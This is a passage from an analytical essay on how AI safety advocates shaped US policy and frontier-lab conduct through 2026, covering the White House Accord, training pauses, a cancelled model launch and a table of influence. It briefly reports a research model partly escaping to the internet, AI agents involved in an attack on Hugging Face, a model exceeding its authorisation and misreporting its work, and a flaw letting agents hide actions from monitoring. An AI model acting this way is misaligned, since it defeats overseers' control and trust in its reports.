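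Safety groups had pressed for this, but so had state politicians who wanted to protect their own powers. The election also changed who would control the bill. Congress hasn't passed any version of it. Advocates have been more successful at preserving state laws than at getting a national one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, an outside auditor assess them, and an independent board committee oversee the work.

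Advocates had proposed most of these measures, and the Accord shows how familiar their ideas had become, even to an administration that opposed Utah's bill. But the Accord is voluntary, and it says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Biden had obtained voluntary safety promises from similar companies in 2023. The Accord may also help its signatories resist binding rules, because they can say they have already agreed to police themselves.

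The Accord's first deadlines are close. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by 31 January. If the companies publish the auditors' findings, the Accord may prove more useful than its single page suggests. Nobody can fine a company under the Accord for missing these dates.

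### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 are the most important test of changed conduct, because the company gave up time it could have spent on new models. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, a research model at OpenAI got partly through to the internet because of a configuration mistake, and the company stopped training its strongest models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident.

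At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done.

Security incidents explain the training pauses best. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, and the second followed the September escape. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI fixed the flaws that AI agents had found while trying to break through its defences, and it cut models in training off from the live internet. These changes repaired a particular weakness, and OpenAI did not wait for the wider progress on alignment that advocates wanted. The employees' letter of 28 July may have made the first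 pause easier to announce, but OpenAI had discovered its agents' role in the attack a week earlier.

Commercial caution probably mattered more for the cancelled launch. A business will not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, even if nobody there worries about extinction. OpenAI also had investors to reassure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing might be a coincidence, but the delay was short enough for OpenAI to remain competitive.

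Advocates probably had more effect on what OpenAI did during and after the pauses than on whether it paused. After the July attack, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, and their organisations helped establish what the agents had done. Redwood could do this partly because Coefficient had given it a grant of about $36.6 million. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

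OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes further changes. The company now monitors all internal use of frontier models that involves tools, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and asks for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Safety researchers had spent years developing and promoting such methods, without which OpenAI might have paused for just as long and learned less.

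The safety committee that Christiano joined oversees some of these decisions, but that doesn't show it ordered any of them. Minutes recording who first proposed each pause and who objected would be much better evidence. So would a case in which OpenAI held back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous only in ways they wouldn't notice.

### What the advocates lost

Several gains were short-lived. Biden's reporting rules lasted less than 15 months. OpenAI reportedly broke its promise to give its superalignment team computing power, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The last two are especially bad signs because advocates worked at both companies and had helped make the promises.

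AI also kept improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of AI capabilities. The best model's score rose by 16.5 points between March 2023 and December 2024, from 125.8 to 142.3. Over the next 21 months, an equally long period, it rose by 24.7 points, to 167. Epoch revises its scores between editions, but the changes are far too small to reverse the comparison. These figures show no sign that influence had slowed AI down by 2026. However, the index doesn't measure danger, and a more capable model can come with better safeguards.

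The table leaves out the advocates' part in founding the companies, which may have sped up the same progress.

| Type of influence | Near the start | Near the end | Confidence in crediting advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $3.28 million spent by the field (2015) | About $400 million in grants from one funder (2025) | High |
| Staff | About 30 researchers (2017) | About 600 technical and 500 other staff (2025) | High |
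| Posts | One seat on OpenAI's board (2017) | Posts at OpenAI, Anthropic and government testing institutes (2026) | High for the appointments, low for their effects |
| Attention | Two institutes doing almost all the work (2014) | A priority for the new US Congress (2026) | Medium |
| Binding state rules | No frontier safety law (2015) | Laws in California, New York and Illinois (2026) | High for California, medium for New York, low to medium for Illinois |
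| Binding EU rules | None for general-purpose models (2015) | Testing and reporting duties (2026) | Medium |
| Voluntary rules | No White House agreement (2015) | White House Accord (2026) | Low to medium |
| Developers' conduct | No comparable pause (2015) | Training pauses and a cancelled launch (2026) | Low for the decisions, medium for the methods |

### The missing comparison

Knowing what advocates achieved requires comparing the actual world with one in which they had stayed out of politics and the AI companies. The table doesn't make this comparison in any row, but the omission matters less for money and staff, because few other people were trying to build the field.

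Suppose advocates back ten bills, each with a 30% chance of becoming law with their help and a 20% chance without it (the numbers are invented). On average, three bills pass, and two would have passed anyway. The advocates have gained one law, but nobody can tell which one. If they claim credit for all three, they overstate their influence threefold. A critic who notices that each bill already had some support might wrongly conclude that the advocates achieved nothing.

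The value of a law also depends on how much it reduces risk. The additional law is worth a great deal if it has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, but almost nothing if it only leads companies to publish longer documents. Researchers can't use past catastrophes to estimate the law's effect, because no AI catastrophe on the scale that advocates fear has happened.

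Better comparisons are possible for smaller questions. Researchers could compare states where safety groups sponsored bills with politically similar states where they didn't. They could also compare how companies with many safety staff and companies with few responded to the same security flaw. Both comparisons would be biased, because advocates choose states where they expect to succeed and people worried about safety prefer to work for careful companies. Still, if companies with hardly any safety staff paused as quickly and for as long as OpenAI did, fear of another break-in was probably enough to make them pause.
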